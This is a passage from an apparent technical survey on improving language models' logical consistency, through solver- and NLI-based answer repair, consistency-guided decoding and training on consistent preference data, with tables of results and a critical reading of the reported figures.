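| Are all cats mammals? | Yes | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Is Tom a cat? | Yes | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Is Tom a mammal? | No | 60% | **Yes** | Yes |
| Are all whales fish? | Yes | 90% | Yes | No |
| Is Moby a whale? | Yes | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Is Moby a fish? | No | 60% | **Yes** | No |

In Tom's case, the repair corrects the one wrong answer, raising the score from two out of three to three. In Moby's case, it changes a correct answer to fit the false belief that whales are fish, and the score drops to one. The two cases have the same logical form and confidence levels, so a program that looks only at those can't repair Tom's answers without damaging Moby's. Repair by this rule helps when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Otherwise, the program needs outside evidence, such as a reference book that classifies whales.

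BeliefBank, an early system from 2021, stored a model's answers and used a solver to change those that clashed with others under a fixed list of constraints. ConCoRD, described in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), removed the need for such a list by using an NLI model to estimate which pairs of answers conflict.

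### Repairing answers with a solver

The case files of Salla and colleagues come with premises, so a repair program has something besides the model's own beliefs to check against. When the solver finds that a new answer has caused a contradiction, it picks out the commitments that clash. Repair then has three steps:

1. The model sees the clash and proposes a new label for the current question, a weaker commitment, or the withdrawal of an earlier answer.
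2. The solver checks the proposal. Among proposals that work, the program prefers those that withdraw the fewest earlier answers.
3. If two attempts fail, the program changes the current answer to "unknown".

With this loop, the share of DeepSeek-R1's bundles that were consistent rose from 56% to 94%, while its accuracy rose only from 80% to 85%. Majority voting, by comparison, gave 86% accuracy but only 63% consistency. Two methods can thus be almost equally accurate and differ by 31 points in consistency. (As noted earlier, these results are hard to reconcile with the public version of the data.)

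Most of the gain didn't require the model to reconsider its answers. A simpler version that changes any clashing answer to "unknown" reached 88% consistency and 82% accuracy. In a separate test of this version, DeepSeek-R1's consistency rose by 30 points, but its share of "unknown" answers rose by only one point. This is puzzling because fixing a bundle means changing at least one of its roughly five answers to "unknown". The share should have risen by about six points, unless the model gave fewer "unknown" answers elsewhere.

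A repaired bundle can still contain errors. In the earlier example, exactly one of Ann, Bob and Cal has a key, Ann doesn't have it, and the model wrongly concludes that neither Bob nor Cal has it. Changing the answer about Cal to "unknown" makes the formula satisfiable, but the unsupported claim about Bob remains.

Once the solver has the premises and a statement in logical form, it could also check whether the premises entail the statement or its negation, which would determine the correct label. Checking only for contradictions makes more sense when the formal premises are incomplete. *LogicVault* describes a similar loop for ordinary conversations, where the solver checks each new response against a stored record of the model's earlier ones.

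ConsistencyBench's repair method, consistency-guided decoding, uses an NLI model instead of a solver. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* reports average gains of 6.6 points in set-level consistency and 2.8 points in accuracy across 17 models. GPT-4o had the largest consistency gain, at 19.7 points.

If set-level consistency means that every answer in a set is correct, the gain in accuracy could explain most of the average gain in consistency. For a model that is 70% to 83% accurate and makes independent errors, answering 2.8% more of the questions correctly would raise the share of fully correct sets by about four to seven points. The much larger gain from the solver loop isn't comparable, because a case-file bundle can count as consistent even if some of its answers are wrong.

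### Training models to be consistent

Training can also reduce contradictions, without requiring a check of every answer. Ghosh and colleagues used supervised training to improve consistency on compound statements about facts. Because supervised training uses correct answers, it can make a model more consistent just by making it more accurate.

Other methods reward agreement directly. Yadla, in *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, penalizes a model for representing logically equivalent prompts differently. A model could minimize this penalty by representing every prompt identically, so Yadla combines it with ordinary training on correct outputs. The balance matters because, in Bao and colleagues' results described earlier, similar training made one model more consistent across equivalent rules but less responsive when a needed rule was missing.

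Liu and colleagues made the training data consistent instead. They started with people's judgments of which of two summaries was better and flipped 10% of them at random to imitate careless labeling. They then ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and generated a new set of comparisons from the ranking. Because the new comparisons all come from one ranking, they can't contain a cycle. The table shows how Llama-3-8B did after training on each version of the data.

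| Training data | Agreement with people | No cycles among five | Same verdict in both orders | Reversed when negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Judgments with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Comparisons from the ranking | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Same, plus negated comparisons | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the flawed judgments improved agreement with people and two of the three kinds of consistency. Making the data consistent then reduced cycles and order effects a little further, and adding negated comparisons raised the negation score by 27 points. Agreement with people stayed at about 70% after both changes.
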